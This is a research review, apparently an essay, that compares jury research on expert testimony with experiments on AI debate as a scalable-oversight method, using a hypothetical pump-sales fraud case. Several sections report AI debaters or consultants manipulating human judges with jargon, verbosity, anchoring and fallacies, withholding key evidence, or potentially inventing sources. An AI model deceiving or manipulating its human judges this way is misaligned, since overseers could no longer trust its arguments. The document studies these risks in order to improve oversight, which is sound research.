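When two copies of the same AI model debate, the judge cannot use credentials or fees to choose between them. This removes some misleading cues, but credentials can also be informative. Jargon, fluency and length remain as cues, and training can adjust all three to suit the judge.

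### Jurors do attend to content

Evidence from real trials is more encouraging. Shari Seidman Diamond and colleagues studied 50 civil juries in Arizona, where jurors can question witnesses, and their data included recordings of deliberations. Hans reports that jurors asked experts 257 questions, of which only 5.8% were about credentials or experience. A third were about causation, and others were about the basis for the expert's conclusions. We might expect jurors who relied mainly on cues to ask few questions, or to ask mostly about experts' backgrounds. During deliberations, jurors discussed credentials but also tried to work out whether the experts were right.

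In interviews published in 2003, Sanja Kutnjak Ivković and Hans found that civil jurors judged both the experts and their testimony. Hans thinks that misunderstanding the evidence seldom leads juries to a wrong verdict, as far as researchers can detect such errors. She also thinks that jurors may fall back on cues when experts conflict over difficult science.

These findings are compatible with the mock trials. The Arizona jurors could ask about things they didn't understand, whereas Cooper and colleagues' volunteers watched a video and filled in a questionnaire alone. The Arizona jurors' questions also show what they were trying to do, but not whether they succeeded.

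Even jurors who follow an expert closely can go wrong if the expert leaves something out. Richard Lempert, a legal scholar, reviewed 13 complex trials and judged 11 of the verdicts highly or moderately defensible. Hans describes one of Lempert's examples of what went wrong in other cases. Several people with asbestosis, a lung disease, sued together, and their expert said that the disease gets worse over time. The jury assumed that every plaintiff would become as ill as the worst-affected one and awarded damages accordingly. The disease varies a great deal, but the defence called nobody to explain this. Only an opposing expert could have told the jurors what was missing from the testimony they relied on.

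People also examine evidence more critically when they dislike its conclusion. In a classic experiment that Hans describes, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two studies, one finding that it deterred crime and the other that it did not. Each group was more convinced by the study that supported its view, and the mixed evidence left the groups further apart. Both groups paid attention to content, but they held the study they disagreed with to a stricter standard.

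### Sensitivity and scepticism

In *Daubert*, a 1993 case about expert evidence, the US Supreme Court suggested that cross-examination and opposing evidence would protect jurors from bad science that got past the trial judge. The psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera has spent much of her career testing this and describes the results in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*.

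An opposing expert can increase jurors' sensitivity, meaning that they trust sound evidence more than unsound evidence, or their scepticism, meaning that they trust all of it less. These effects are easy to confuse. In the invented figures below, half the jurors hear an expert with a sound study and half hear one with a flawed study. Jurors are right if they accept the sound study or reject the flawed one.

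| What the jurors hear | Accept the sound study | Accept the flawed study | Jurors who are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opposing expert | 70% | 60% | 55% |
| An opposing expert who increases sensitivity | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| An opposing expert who increases scepticism | 45% | 35% | 55% |

Both opposing experts greatly reduce belief in the flawed study. But the expert who increases scepticism also persuades many jurors to reject the sound study, and the proportion of jurors who are right does not change. A researcher who tested only the flawed study would wrongly conclude that both experts had worked.

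Hans summarises an experiment in which Levett and Kovera asked members of the public, acting as jurors, to read a criminal case where the defence called an expert whose research was either good or poor. Some also read testimony from an opposing expert. The jurors could tell good research from poor to some extent. Those who also read the opposing expert's testimony were no better at this, but they were more doubtful of expert testimony in general, even when the defence expert's research was good.

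Jurors returned more guilty verdicts because they had come to doubt the expert who was helping the defendant. It made no difference whether the opposing expert explained what was wrong with the research or whether the research was sound.

Levett found the same pattern in further experiments covering a sexual harassment case, research on children's suggestibility and a murder trial. *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science* (Levett, 2005) reports inconclusive results from attempts to improve the opposing expert's testimony.

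Kovera suggests in *Expert Evidence* that when experts disagree, jurors tend to conclude that the experts are hired guns or that scientists haven't settled the question. Either conclusion gives jurors a reason to doubt both experts without examining their arguments. Something similar could happen in AI debate, where a judge might treat disagreement as a sign that nobody knows the answer. That would be a mistake, because the protocol requires disagreement on every question.

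Some opposing experts are more effective. Hans reports that an expert who called a crime-scene fingerprint too poor to judge, or said that it ruled out the defendant, cancelled the effect of the prosecution's fingerprint evidence. A more general warning about error rates had a smaller effect. In another experiment, a defence expert reduced the influence of a firearms examiner by describing research on the limits of the examiner's method. These results show that opposing experts can persuade jurors. To show that they also make jurors more sensitive to the quality of evidence, researchers would have to check that jurors still believed a sound fingerprint match after hearing an opposing expert.

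The clearest success came from an opposing expert who used a visual demonstration. As Kovera explains in the Association for Psychological Science article, the demonstration took jurors through the flaws in a study and showed how each one undermined the conclusion. Jurors then became better at telling reliable from unreliable evidence. This suggests that an AI debater should have to say which step of the other side's argument fails and what follows if it does. In the pump debate, the debater who opposes the sale could point to the log entry for 8 January and name the condition in the accounting standard that the company failed to meet. That would be much more useful than saying that the other debater's case is unreliable.

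### Other ways to question experts

Cross-examination also has a mixed record. According to Kovera's review, informed questions helped mock jurors notice that a study had no control group, meaning a group that did not receive the treatment, for comparison. Questions did not help them notice that a study had failed to measure what it was supposed to measure, or that a psychological test gave inconsistent results. Perhaps a missing control group is easier to notice than a poor measurement, but three findings from different experiments are not enough to establish this.

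Lawyers may also fail to ask the right questions. Kovera and colleagues showed lawyers either a well-designed study or a flawed one and asked how they would respond. The lawyers planned to attack the study's design as often when it was good as when it was flawed, and 95% said they would ask the trial judge to exclude the testimony. An AI debater with expert knowledge should be better at finding real flaws, but it has the same reason as these lawyers to attack sound work.

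Some courts try to make expert testimony less partisan by appointing their own expert or by questioning both sides' experts together ("hot-tubbing"). In the version of hot-tubbing that Kovera describes, used by some courts in Australia and Canada, the experts first meet without the lawyers and write a joint report on where they agree and disagree. They then testify together about the disagreements and can question each other directly.

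Krauss, Gongola and colleagues (2018), in *Mental state at time of offense in the hot tub*, compared joint questioning of experts with the usual format, using 150 people who had been summoned for jury service. The participants had to decide whether the defendant was insane. The choice of format did not change their verdicts. Joint questioning made the experts who favoured the defence seem more credible, but it did not help participants understand the testimony. Their existing attitudes to the insanity defence influenced their verdicts in both formats.

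Joint testimony does not seem to make the experts more neutral either. Perillo, Perillo and colleagues (2021) asked clinicians and advanced students to assess a defendant's criminal responsibility in a simulated case. Those working for the prosecution judged the defendant much more responsible than those working for the defence did, and testifying jointly did not reduce the gap. The researchers had placed people on the side they already leaned towards, so part of the gap reflects sincere opinion. The sample also shrank from 93 people to 48 by the testimony stage.

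There is little evidence from real American trials to compare with these experiments. The Civil Jury Project's *Back to Back Experts Fact Sheet* (2016) found only limited examples of joint testimony in the United States and no nationwide survey data.

A simpler reform is to have opposing experts testify one after the other. Hans endorses Diamond's argument that this would make their testimony easier to compare, since they might otherwise appear weeks apart. AI debate already presents opposing arguments together, but Krauss and colleagues' results suggest that letting opponents answer each other directly will not by itself improve a judge's understanding.

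### Rhetorical tricks in an AI debate

In October 2026, Gefei Liu and four colleagues at Brown University tested whether rhetoric could influence people who judge AI debates. The experiment in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* used the detective stories mentioned earlier, in which one debater accuses the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers told one side to use one of four techniques:

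- **Anchoring:** keep returning to the facts presented in the opening speech.
- **Verbosity:** use more words than necessary and add an extra supporting reason.
- **Jargon:** use legal or forensic terms that make the argument sound expert without adding to it.
- **Fallacies:** use bad reasoning, such as treating late evidence as no different from destroyed evidence.

The researchers wrote one ordinary debate for each of four stories. They then altered each debate in 16 ways, writing two versions for every combination of technique and side, which gave 68 debates in all. Only the manipulating side's arguments and rebuttals changed. Before showing the altered debates to people, the researchers tested them on six AI models. They kept a debate only if at least one model moved towards the manipulating side and none moved away, and they rewrote the rest.

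The researchers recruited 400 people online and excluded 31, nearly all for reading implausibly fast. The other 369 each judged one debate, with a 50-cent bonus for identifying the culprit. When the first speaker used one of the techniques, 66.9% of judges chose that speaker, compared with 49.7% when the second speaker used one. The average shift towards the manipulating side was half that gap, or 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

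The estimated shift ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. None of the four shifts was statistically significant alone, and there was no evidence that they differed from one another. The experiment therefore supports the claim that this set of techniques works, but a designer can't use it to decide which of them to ban.

The ordinary debates make the result harder to interpret, because 70.8% of their judges chose the first speaker, slightly more than when the first speaker used a technique. So using a technique seems to have helped second speakers a lot and first speakers not at all. But only 72 people judged an ordinary debate, which is too few to be confident about this.

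The researchers selected debates that had already influenced an AI judge, so 8.6 points may overstate the effect of typical jargon or padding. But training would also select for whatever worked, so the choice is reasonable for a test of debate as a training method. A more serious limitation is that the opponent's speeches stayed the same whether or not the other side used a technique. An opponent who could respond might have told the judge that the forensic terms added nothing. The experiment shows that judges are vulnerable to these techniques when nobody points them out.

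#### Noticing the trick did not help

When asked about bias after choosing a culprit, the judges reported noticing it in 55% of the altered debates and 49% of the ordinary ones. Of the 297 people who judged an altered debate, 88 correctly identified the manipulating side. Those 88 chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

Yet these 88 people were no better at finding the culprit. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 51% for the others. The researchers had the right side use the techniques as often as the wrong side, so judges who marked down the manipulating side lost about as many correct answers as they gained. Warning debate judges about rhetoric could also make them more sceptical but no more accurate if it teaches them to distrust a style without helping them assess the argument.

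Accuracy was poor overall, with about 52% of all judges finding the culprit and about the same share in ordinary debates. The stories were difficult because the researchers had chosen the rival suspect to be the innocent person earlier readers suspected most. Nobody judged the stories without a debate, so these figures don't show whether the debates helped.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% of the time when that debater spoke second. The researchers attribute this difference to speaking order. But each story appeared in only one order, and the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first in the two stories that people found easiest, so the difference could be due to the stories. Researchers would need to run every story in both orders to separate the two explanations.

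Judges' confidence didn't predict their accuracy either. Judges who rated their confidence at six or seven out of seven were right less than half the time. People who said they knew detective stories well were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who didn't.

Overall, judges who relied mainly on physical evidence in their written explanations were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest, but they didn't do better in every story. In one story about a stolen necklace, many judges suspected a colonel because his large pockets gave him somewhere to hide it. The better clue was a set of heel marks in the carpet, and 85% of the judges who relied on physical evidence found the culprit, compared with 25% of the others. In a different story, judges who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest.

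Relying on physical evidence did not protect judges from the techniques either. In altered debates, judges who relied on it chose the manipulating side 69% of the time. They may have examined the content, as the Arizona jurors did, while the presentation influenced which parts of it seemed important.

### How to test for sensitivity

A debate protocol should be tested on both sound and unsound arguments, because a judge who doubted every argument would pass a test that used only unsound ones. A designer could write two versions of the pump case. In one, the warehouse log shows pumps leaving for other buyers in January. In the other, every pump stays in the warehouse until the customer who ordered it asks for delivery. In both versions, the debater who disputes the sale argues as forcefully as the evidence allows.

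If the protocol works, the debater making the accusation will win much more often in the version where the pumps went to other buyers than in the version where they didn't. The designer can then change one feature, such as letting the opponent quote the log, and see whether the difference grows. If the debater's win rate falls by the same amount in both versions, the change has made judges more skeptical of the accusation but no better at judging whether it is true.

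Doubt is harder to detect in a debate than in a criminal trial. Jurors who are unsure about the prosecution's case should acquit, but a debate judge usually has to name a winner. A judge who trusts neither debater may choose by length, style or an existing belief, and the verdict will look like any other. Asking judges how likely each answer is to be right would reveal this doubt, because general doubt would pull their estimates towards 50% on sound and unsound cases alike. The designer should also have the right side use any rhetorical technique as often as the wrong side, as the Brown researchers did. Otherwise, judges could score well by distrusting whoever uses the most jargon.

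## Does hearing both sides lead a lay judge to the right answer?

Courts rarely find out whether a verdict was right, although an appeal may later expose a mistake. Researchers who study AI debate can check a judge's decision because they choose questions whose answers they already know. They can count how often judges are right after hearing both sides, and compare that with how often judges are right after hearing one side or neither.

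### Short debates about a story the judge could read

The first careful tests found no benefit from hearing both sides. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used questions about science-fiction stories of around 5,000 words, such as what showed that a space pilot was humble. Professional writers argued for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one, and picked out up to three short passages in support. 194 people recruited online chose between the two answers. They had 90 seconds with the story, and some also saw the passages, or both the passages and the arguments.

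People did best when they had the passages but no arguments. A quarter of those who answered a follow-up survey said they mistrusted the arguments, but were no more or less accurate than the others. The writers had not seen each other's work, so nobody had pointed out the flaws in the wrong argument.

The researchers therefore added a reply to each argument. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), they kept the best 16 of 32 judges from a pilot and gave them up to five minutes for each judgement. Judges were right 72.2% of the time with the arguments and replies, and 74.8% of the time with only the story and the selected passages. Judges could also decline to answer, and when the researchers increased the reward for declining if unsure, the figures fell to 64.7% and 66.7%. The difference between the two conditions was not statistically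 significant under either reward scheme.

These judges could search the story themselves, so they didn't depend on the debaters. A fraud juror who has a laptop full of exhibits but no time to read them is in a weaker position.

### Taking the story away

An experiment at New York University, described in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used the same kind of question but let only the debaters read the story. The judge saw their arguments and any passages they quoted. Researchers call this information asymmetry.

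Nineteen people took turns as debaters and judges, 12 of them from the university's debating team. In each round a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could question the debaters, stated how likely each answer was to be right, and decided when to stop. The judge's score was

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. Ignoring the charge for extra rounds, a judge who says 50% scores −1. One who says 90% scores −0.15 if right and −3.32 if wrong, so it doesn't pay to exaggerate.

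Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Nobody judged without help, but in 91% of debates the judge's opening estimate was within five points of 50%, so unaided judges would have done little better than chance. The gap between debate and consultancy is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). The researchers also added consultancy partway through the project, by which time the mix of participants had changed.

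The consultants revealed more of the story than the debaters, an average of 5.8% compared with 3.5%. But a dishonest consultant could choose what to reveal. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong answer, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from the consultant. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to quote that evidence.

The researchers also tried GPT-4 in place of the human experts, and debate's advantage disappeared. Judges were right in 78% of AI debates and 80% of AI consultancies. GPT-4 often repeated quotations and seldom answered its opponent's points. It was also worse than the human experts at deceiving judges. When it argued for the wrong answer as a consultant, judges still got the right answer 87% of the time, compared with 60% for human consultants. So a consultancy can look safe simply because the adviser is bad at deception.

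In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used stronger AI debaters. For each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of its argument, and another copy of the model selected the one most likely to persuade. Debates ran for three rounds, and both debate and consultancy transcripts had a 900-word limit. The researchers collected 953 judgements from 21 people on 47 questions.

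Judges were right 88% of the time in debates and 78% of the time in consultancies. In a separate test on 24 questions, people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Earlier research found that people who could read the whole story were right about 89% of the time, so judges in debates did almost as well without reading it.

Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy. Unlike in the detective-story experiment at Brown, judges' confidence was a useful sign of whether they were right. In the debates without questioning, judges gave about 65% of their answers with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those answers were right. Khan and colleagues' judges had practised for weeks, and the researchers had picked them from a group of 30 for agreeing with one another and explaining their answers well. Courts don't select jurors that way, so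 the 88%, like the Maxwell result, is weaker evidence about ordinary jurors.

Khan and colleagues read the transcript of every wrong judgement. In 67% of the debates judged wrongly, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations. In 74% of the consultancies judged wrongly, the judge could not extract the key evidence from a consultant who was hiding it. More skilled debaters could fix the first problem, but more skilled consultants would probably make the second one worse.

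The result also depends on the quotation tool, which checked each quotation against the story. Khan and colleagues point out that without it, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge would have no way of knowing. Hiding the source from judges also isn't enough to make debate work. The judges in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* had not read the detective stories, and only about half of them found the culprit.

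### Judges who already have an opinion

Jurors may well have views about company directors, whereas nobody has strong views about an invented space pilot. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested debate on a subject people did have views about, COVID-19. Its judges were 34 people who broadly accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. They assessed claims such as that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones, answering before and after a three-round debate or consultancy with GPT-4o. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

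Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. The final gap of 10 points slightly overstates the benefit of debate, because judges in the debate sessions started nearly two points ahead.

Debate helped both groups by about seven points. They differed in how they responded to a single adviser:

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
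|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the consensus | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Sceptics | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

For the sceptics, the difference between debate and consultancy at the end was not statistically significant. The evidence that an opponent helps therefore comes mainly from people who accepted the consensus. A lone adviser often talked these people out of correct answers.

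Debate seems to have protected right answers better than it corrected wrong ones. Judges who started out right were much less likely to end up wrong after a debate than after a consultancy, whether their initial confidence was low, moderate or high. When a consultant argued against a judge's initial right answer, the judge kept it only 49% of the time. Judges who started out wrong were not significantly more likely to correct themselves after a debate than after a consultancy. Among the most confident of them, a third did so after a debate and 42% after a consultancy.

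This matters for a jury because a defence that arrives weeks after the prosecution has to correct a belief jurors have already formed, which is harder than protecting one. In these debates, by contrast, both sides spoke in every round.

Judges' confidence was also more accurate after debate than after consultancy, in which they heard only one adviser, though it remained poor. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a judge's stated probability and what turned out to be true. Lower scores are better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is slightly worse than their score after debate but better than their score after consultancy.

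### What debate has to beat

Most of these experiments compare debate with a consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time. That shows what an opponent adds, but not whether people should use debate instead of just asking the AI model, because a model free to choose its answer is usually right more than half the time.

If a model answers 75% of questions correctly, a judge who always agrees with it will also be right 75% of the time. A judge who hears two copies of the model debate and is right 70% of the time may do better than under consultancy, but does worse than by always agreeing with the model. Similarly, a jury that convicted every defendant would be right whenever the defendant was guilty. That might be most of the time, but it wouldn't make the jury a good one.

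Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, argue that researchers should also compare their methods with "open consultancy", in which the model argues for the answer it prefers. They knew of no published experiment with human judges and a leading model as the adviser in which a scalable oversight method had beaten open consultancy. This comparison can't replace the usual one, because agreeing with a model offers no protection if it lies on purpose. But if a method does no better than open consultancy, the experiment hasn't shown that the judge contributes anything.

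#### Knowing some of the answers already

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people chatting with an AI model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model could alone. The reanalysis suggests that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This is a simpler explanation than the one the results had seemed to support, that people had learned to catch the model's mistakes.

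Suppose, for example, that the model gets 70 out of 100 questions right. A person knows 30 of the answers, including 10 that the model gets wrong, and defers to the model on the other 70 questions. Together they get 80 right, although the person hasn't found any flaws in the model's reasoning. If a better model also gets those 10 right, it will score 80 by itself and the person will add nothing. Scalable oversight is for questions where the person has no such knowledge to contribute.

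On the general-knowledge questions in Bowman and colleagues' data, people sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. They were most accurate when they sent none. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since people may have sent more messages on harder questions. The pattern didn't appear on questions about invented stories, where nobody could know the answer in advance.

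The argument applies to an experiment with a chat assistant, not to the debate experiments. The judges in the New York experiment and in Khan and colleagues' experiment knew nothing about the stories, so they could not have succeeded this way. The argument may partly apply to the COVID-19 claims, since people already knew something about them.

#### Research that confirms the adviser's answer

In the smaller of two experiments by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people chatted with an AI model that was right 75% of the time by itself. With its help, they were right 69% of the time. Those who also saw one argument for each answer were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model's 75%.

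In the main experiment, 106 people each answered 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Half also received the model's suggestions for what to investigate.

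The model was again right 75% of the time. People with its suggestions were right 73% of the time and people without them 74%, so their research made them no more accurate than if they had agreed with every answer. The research did make them more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the model and had taken this as a sign that it was right. For the questions the model got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

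A juror who hears an accountant explain why the sales were proper and can't think of an objection might reason the same way. In a debate, the opponent is supposed to supply that objection, but Recchia and colleagues didn't test a debate in which the two sides answer each other. They say we can learn little about scalable oversight in general from their results.

#### Evidence without the argument

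Debate should also have to help the judge more than the evidence alone does. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people checked claims with the help of ChatGPT. Compared with seeing a single explanation, seeing one for each side made them more accurate when the single explanation was wrong, but somewhat less accurate when it was right. Overall, they did no better with both explanations than with passages retrieved by a search.

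*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that fact-checkers relied too much on an AI assistant when it gave its verdict, confidence and explanation. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed them only search results and evidence. Parrish and colleagues' judges also did best with selected passages and no arguments. When Khan and colleagues used an AI model as the judge, it was more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments.

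Debaters are still needed, because someone has to find the right line in a long document, and a rival has a strong reason to find the line that the other side left out. But perhaps much of the benefit of debate comes from this search and little from the speeches. Researchers could test this by showing one group of human judges a full debate and another group only the quotations that each side picked.

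### Lacking the documents and lacking the skill

In debate experiments with information asymmetry, as in a fraud trial, the two sides know more of the evidence than the person judging. A judge in the New York experiment saw 3.5% of the story, and the juror in Counsel saw much of the evidence only as extracts. Both depended on each side to show what the other had left out.

But the judges in these experiments had the skill to answer the questions and lacked only the text of the story, so the right quotation could settle a question. A juror may have the accounting standard, the warehouse log and plenty of time, and still be unable to work out what follows from them. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters differed from their judges only in access to information, and that future AI systems may also reason better than their judges.

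A group at New York University tried to test this directly. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes how people who had never programmed judged which of two outputs a piece of code would produce, with AI models either debating the answer or arguing for one side. Seeing the code would not have helped these judges much. The group dropped the project after two pilots, mainly because the models, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, could not argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions. Today's models are far more capable, so the experiment may be worth repeating.

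There is more evidence about people who work through hard reasoning problems with only one adviser. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 questions that people often get wrong, mostly about physics, probability and logic. The questions included all the information needed to answer them, yet a group of students who tried them averaged 47%, slightly worse than guessing. Participants discussed five questions with an AI adviser that was either always right or always wrong on the first four. The researchers measured how often the adviser persuaded them on the fifth.

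When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable adviser persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the reliable adviser persuaded them 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%. So participants could not tell from the arguments alone which adviser had been misleading them. Advisers arguing for the truth had an advantage only when participants were already confident in their own answers.

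Jurors never get feedback on whether their verdict was right. Debate judges in the New York experiment got feedback on their answers after every session, but nobody could provide it for questions that humans can't answer.

Jones and colleagues didn't include an opponent, who might have exposed the bad reasoning. In the nearest positive result, from Carro and colleagues, judges improved from 41.3% to 57.6% after debates about unfamiliar science and technology, with no source text hidden from them. Those judges lacked background knowledge, which a debater can supply in a sentence, but it is less clear that a debater can help a judge who can't follow a difficult argument.

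### Four questions about the £40 million

The pump case raises several kinds of question, and the experiments bear on them unequally.

**Did the company send some of the pumps to other buyers?** The answer is in the warehouse log, which is too long for the judge to read. This question closely resembles those in the story experiments, so debate should work well if both sides can search the log and software checks their quotations against it.

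**Does it matter that the company replaced the missing pumps with identical ones?** A judge can read the log entry alongside the relevant paragraph of the accounting standard and still not know the answer. Recchia and colleagues' questions about contract law are the closest match, and their participants did no better than the model they were checking. Nobody has shown that a full debate would help a human judge with this kind of question. The accounting standard in this example contains a condition that a layperson can apply, but many accounting disputes require harder judgments.

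A juror may come to court with an opinion about whether a respectable company would inflate its sales, and that opinion could affect how he or she reads everything else. The COVID-19 experiment suggests that hearing both sides will help jurors whose first impression is right to keep it, but it gives less reason to expect that confident jurors whose first impression is wrong will change their minds.

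None of the experiments has tested a question like whether a finance director knew that the sales were false. One debate question asked what showed that a space pilot in a story was humble. That also requires the judge to infer something about a person's mind, but careful readers of the story had agreed on the answer. The documents in a fraud trial may not show what a director honestly believed. Even with the stories, Khan and colleagues found that in 14% of the debates that judges got wrong, the right answer depended on large inferences or guesses beyond the text, so no quotation could have settled it.

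## Which aids help lay judges, and by how much?

A lay judge can get a missing fact from a quotation, but can't learn from it how to apply an accounting standard. Courts try to help jurors with both problems by providing aids such as notebooks, written directions, glossaries and charts. The Scottish Government's *Methods of conveying information to jurors*, a review of experiments from several countries, found good evidence for taking notes, hearing the law before the evidence, plain language, written directions, and lists of questions that lead jurors to a verdict. It found much less evidence for transcripts, tablet computers and letting jurors ask questions.

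An aid may change what jurors remember, what they understand or what they decide. Many of the experiments measured only memory. A debate judge who can reread the transcript has less need to remember it, so the results on understanding and verdicts matter more for AI debate.

### Notes and quotations

The best evidence that notes improve decisions comes from Horowitz and Forsterlee (2001), *The effects of note-taking and trial transcript access on mock jury decisions*. Its 195 mock jurors watched an hour-long video of a civil trial with four plaintiffs. Some plaintiffs had stronger claims than others, so there was a legally correct answer about who should receive the most. Juries that took notes awarded more to the plaintiffs with stronger claims, while juries without notes did not distinguish between plaintiffs and awarded more money in total. Notes also helped more than a transcript did,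 perhaps because jurors can find information more easily in their own notes.

This is evidence of sensitivity, since the note-takers did not simply cut every award. Forsterlee, Kent and Horowitz (2005), in *The cognitive effects of jury aids on decision‐making in complex civil litigation*, got a similar result by combining notes with written summaries of the expert testimony. In their study of 279 mock jurors, juries with both aids gave more to the most severely injured people than juries with one aid or neither did, but no more to those with weaker claims.

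Other experiments show gains only in memory. In one that used a complex civil fraud case, students who took notes on 75 minutes of opening speeches remembered more than those who didn't, and those with fuller and better organised notes remembered most, according to the Scottish Government. *Note Taking and Note Reviewing Enhance Jurors' Recall of Trial Information* (Thorley, 2016) found that taking notes on a murder trial improved recall and that rereading the notes improved it further. The rereading took only ten minutes, but courts don't usually set aside time for it, according to the University of Liverpool's *Taking notes boosts memory of jurors, new study finds*.

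Headings also help jurors take fuller notes. In *The Impact of Note Taking Style and Note Availability at Retrieval*, Thorley, Baxter and Lorek gave some mock jurors blank pads and others a notebook with a heading for each witness and each stage of the trial. People with blank pads wrote down 15% of the information in the trial, and people with the notebook wrote down 26%. Those who could consult their organised notes afterwards recalled the most. But neither kind of note changed people's scores on a true-or-false test, their confidence, or the split between guilty and not guilty verdicts. The case had no agreed right answer, so the experiment can't show whether anyone's verdict improved. With or without notes, people thought they remembered about 69% of the trial, far more than they did.

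Evidence from real trials is weaker. The Scottish Government describes two American field experiments by Heuer and Penrod. In the first, judges in Wisconsin allowed notes in some of 67 trials, chosen at random. The note-takers did no better on a test of memory and understanding, but they took it at home without their notes, about two days after the trial on average. In the second, which covered 160 trials, note-takers rated their own memory of the evidence no higher than other jurors did. That result means little if jurors are as bad at judging their own memory as the Liverpool volunteers were.

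Notes also leave out most of a trial. In *The Impact of Prior Trial Experience on Mock Jurors' Note Taking* (Lorek, Centifanti and colleagues, 2019), students recorded 18% of the information in a criminal trial and 12% in a civil one. When they judged a second trial a week later, they wrote more but remembered no more. The same group found in *The impact of individual differences on jurors' note taking during trials* (2019) that people with faster handwriting noted and recalled more of the most important evidence. People who recalled more evidence against the defendant were also more likely to convict. Incomplete notes might therefore bias a verdict, but the verdict could also have shaped what these jurors remembered, because they chose it before writing down their memories.

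Heuer and Penrod found that jurors took proportionally more notes on the defence case, even though it comes last, when jurors might be tired of writing. That is reassuring about ordinary trials, but it doesn't show that jurors would still be taking careful notes in the third month of a fraud trial.

In an AI debate, the equivalent of the organised notebook would be a sheet with a row for each disputed claim and spaces for each side's evidence and reply. An empty space would show the judge that a debater had never answered a point. Researchers could test the sheet by giving it to half the judges and asking the other half to spend the same time rereading the transcript, so that extra time alone couldn't explain any benefit.

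Checked quotations, like jurors' notes, also let people return to the exact evidence while they argue about it. Jurors use their notes this way fairly reliably. In an experiment by Dann and colleagues that the Scottish Government describes, members of three-quarters of the note-taking juries cited their notes while deliberating, and only one citation was wrong, about a witness's surname. The software in the New York experiment and in Khan and colleagues' experiment guarantees that a debater's quotation matches the source. But both experiments gave all their human judges this protection, so they don't show how much it helps.

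To test how much marking genuine quotations helps lay judges, researchers could let debaters invent quotations and mark the genuine ones for only some of the judges. Another group could see the genuine quotations with the surrounding paragraph and the date. If that group judged most accurately, much of the remaining risk of misleading judges would come from selective quotation, such as leaving out the date of a customer's request.

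### Explaining the law before the evidence

The juror who wrote in Counsel expected to wait until the end of a three-month trial to learn what counts as fraud. Some courts also explain the relevant law at the start, so that jurors know which evidence to look for.

The Scottish Government describes an experiment by Smith in which 125 people watched a two-and-a-half-hour video of a homicide trial. Each person heard the law before the evidence, after it, both times or not at all. People who heard it twice understood it better than those who heard it only at the end, though everyone did poorly. Hearing it only at the start had no effect. Halfway through the trial, jurors who had already heard the law were more likely to be undecided, contrary to critics' fear that early instruction would make jurors decide too soon.

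In an experiment by Forsterlee and Horowitz with 120 mock jurors, those who heard the law only at the start of a civil trial remembered more of the trial and distinguished better between strong and weak claims than those who heard it afterwards. Those who also took notes did best. In real criminal trials, Heuer and Penrod found that hearing the law at the start improved understanding slightly, but the effect was only marginally significant.

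Early instruction seems to work by giving jurors a way to organise what they hear. A warning alone does less. *The impact of misinformation presented during jury deliberation on juror memory* (2024) reports that a judge's warning about misinformation had no effect on mock jurors' memory errors or decisions, and a quarter of the jurors did not remember receiving it. In *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity* (2015), a fuller instruction on eyewitness evidence made people doubt strong and weak identifications alike. Those who heard it and those who heard the standard instruction both rated their understanding at about 5.6 out of 6, so they would not have reported a problem.

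*Evaluating witness testimony* (2021) argues that courts should treat instructions as training. The instructions should come before the evidence and explain when and why a particular concern matters. Training for a debate judge would show how to restate a technical sentence in ordinary words and check whether it still supports the debater's answer, rather than just warn the judge to "beware of jargon".

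A debate judge normally sees the question before the debate, but may not see the rule for answering it. In the pump debate, the designer could show the judge the conditions in the accounting standard before the first turn, after the last turn, or both. Smith's result suggests that showing them twice might help most. Debate judges can reread the conditions at any time, so the designer should also record whether they do.

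### Written directions and routes to verdict

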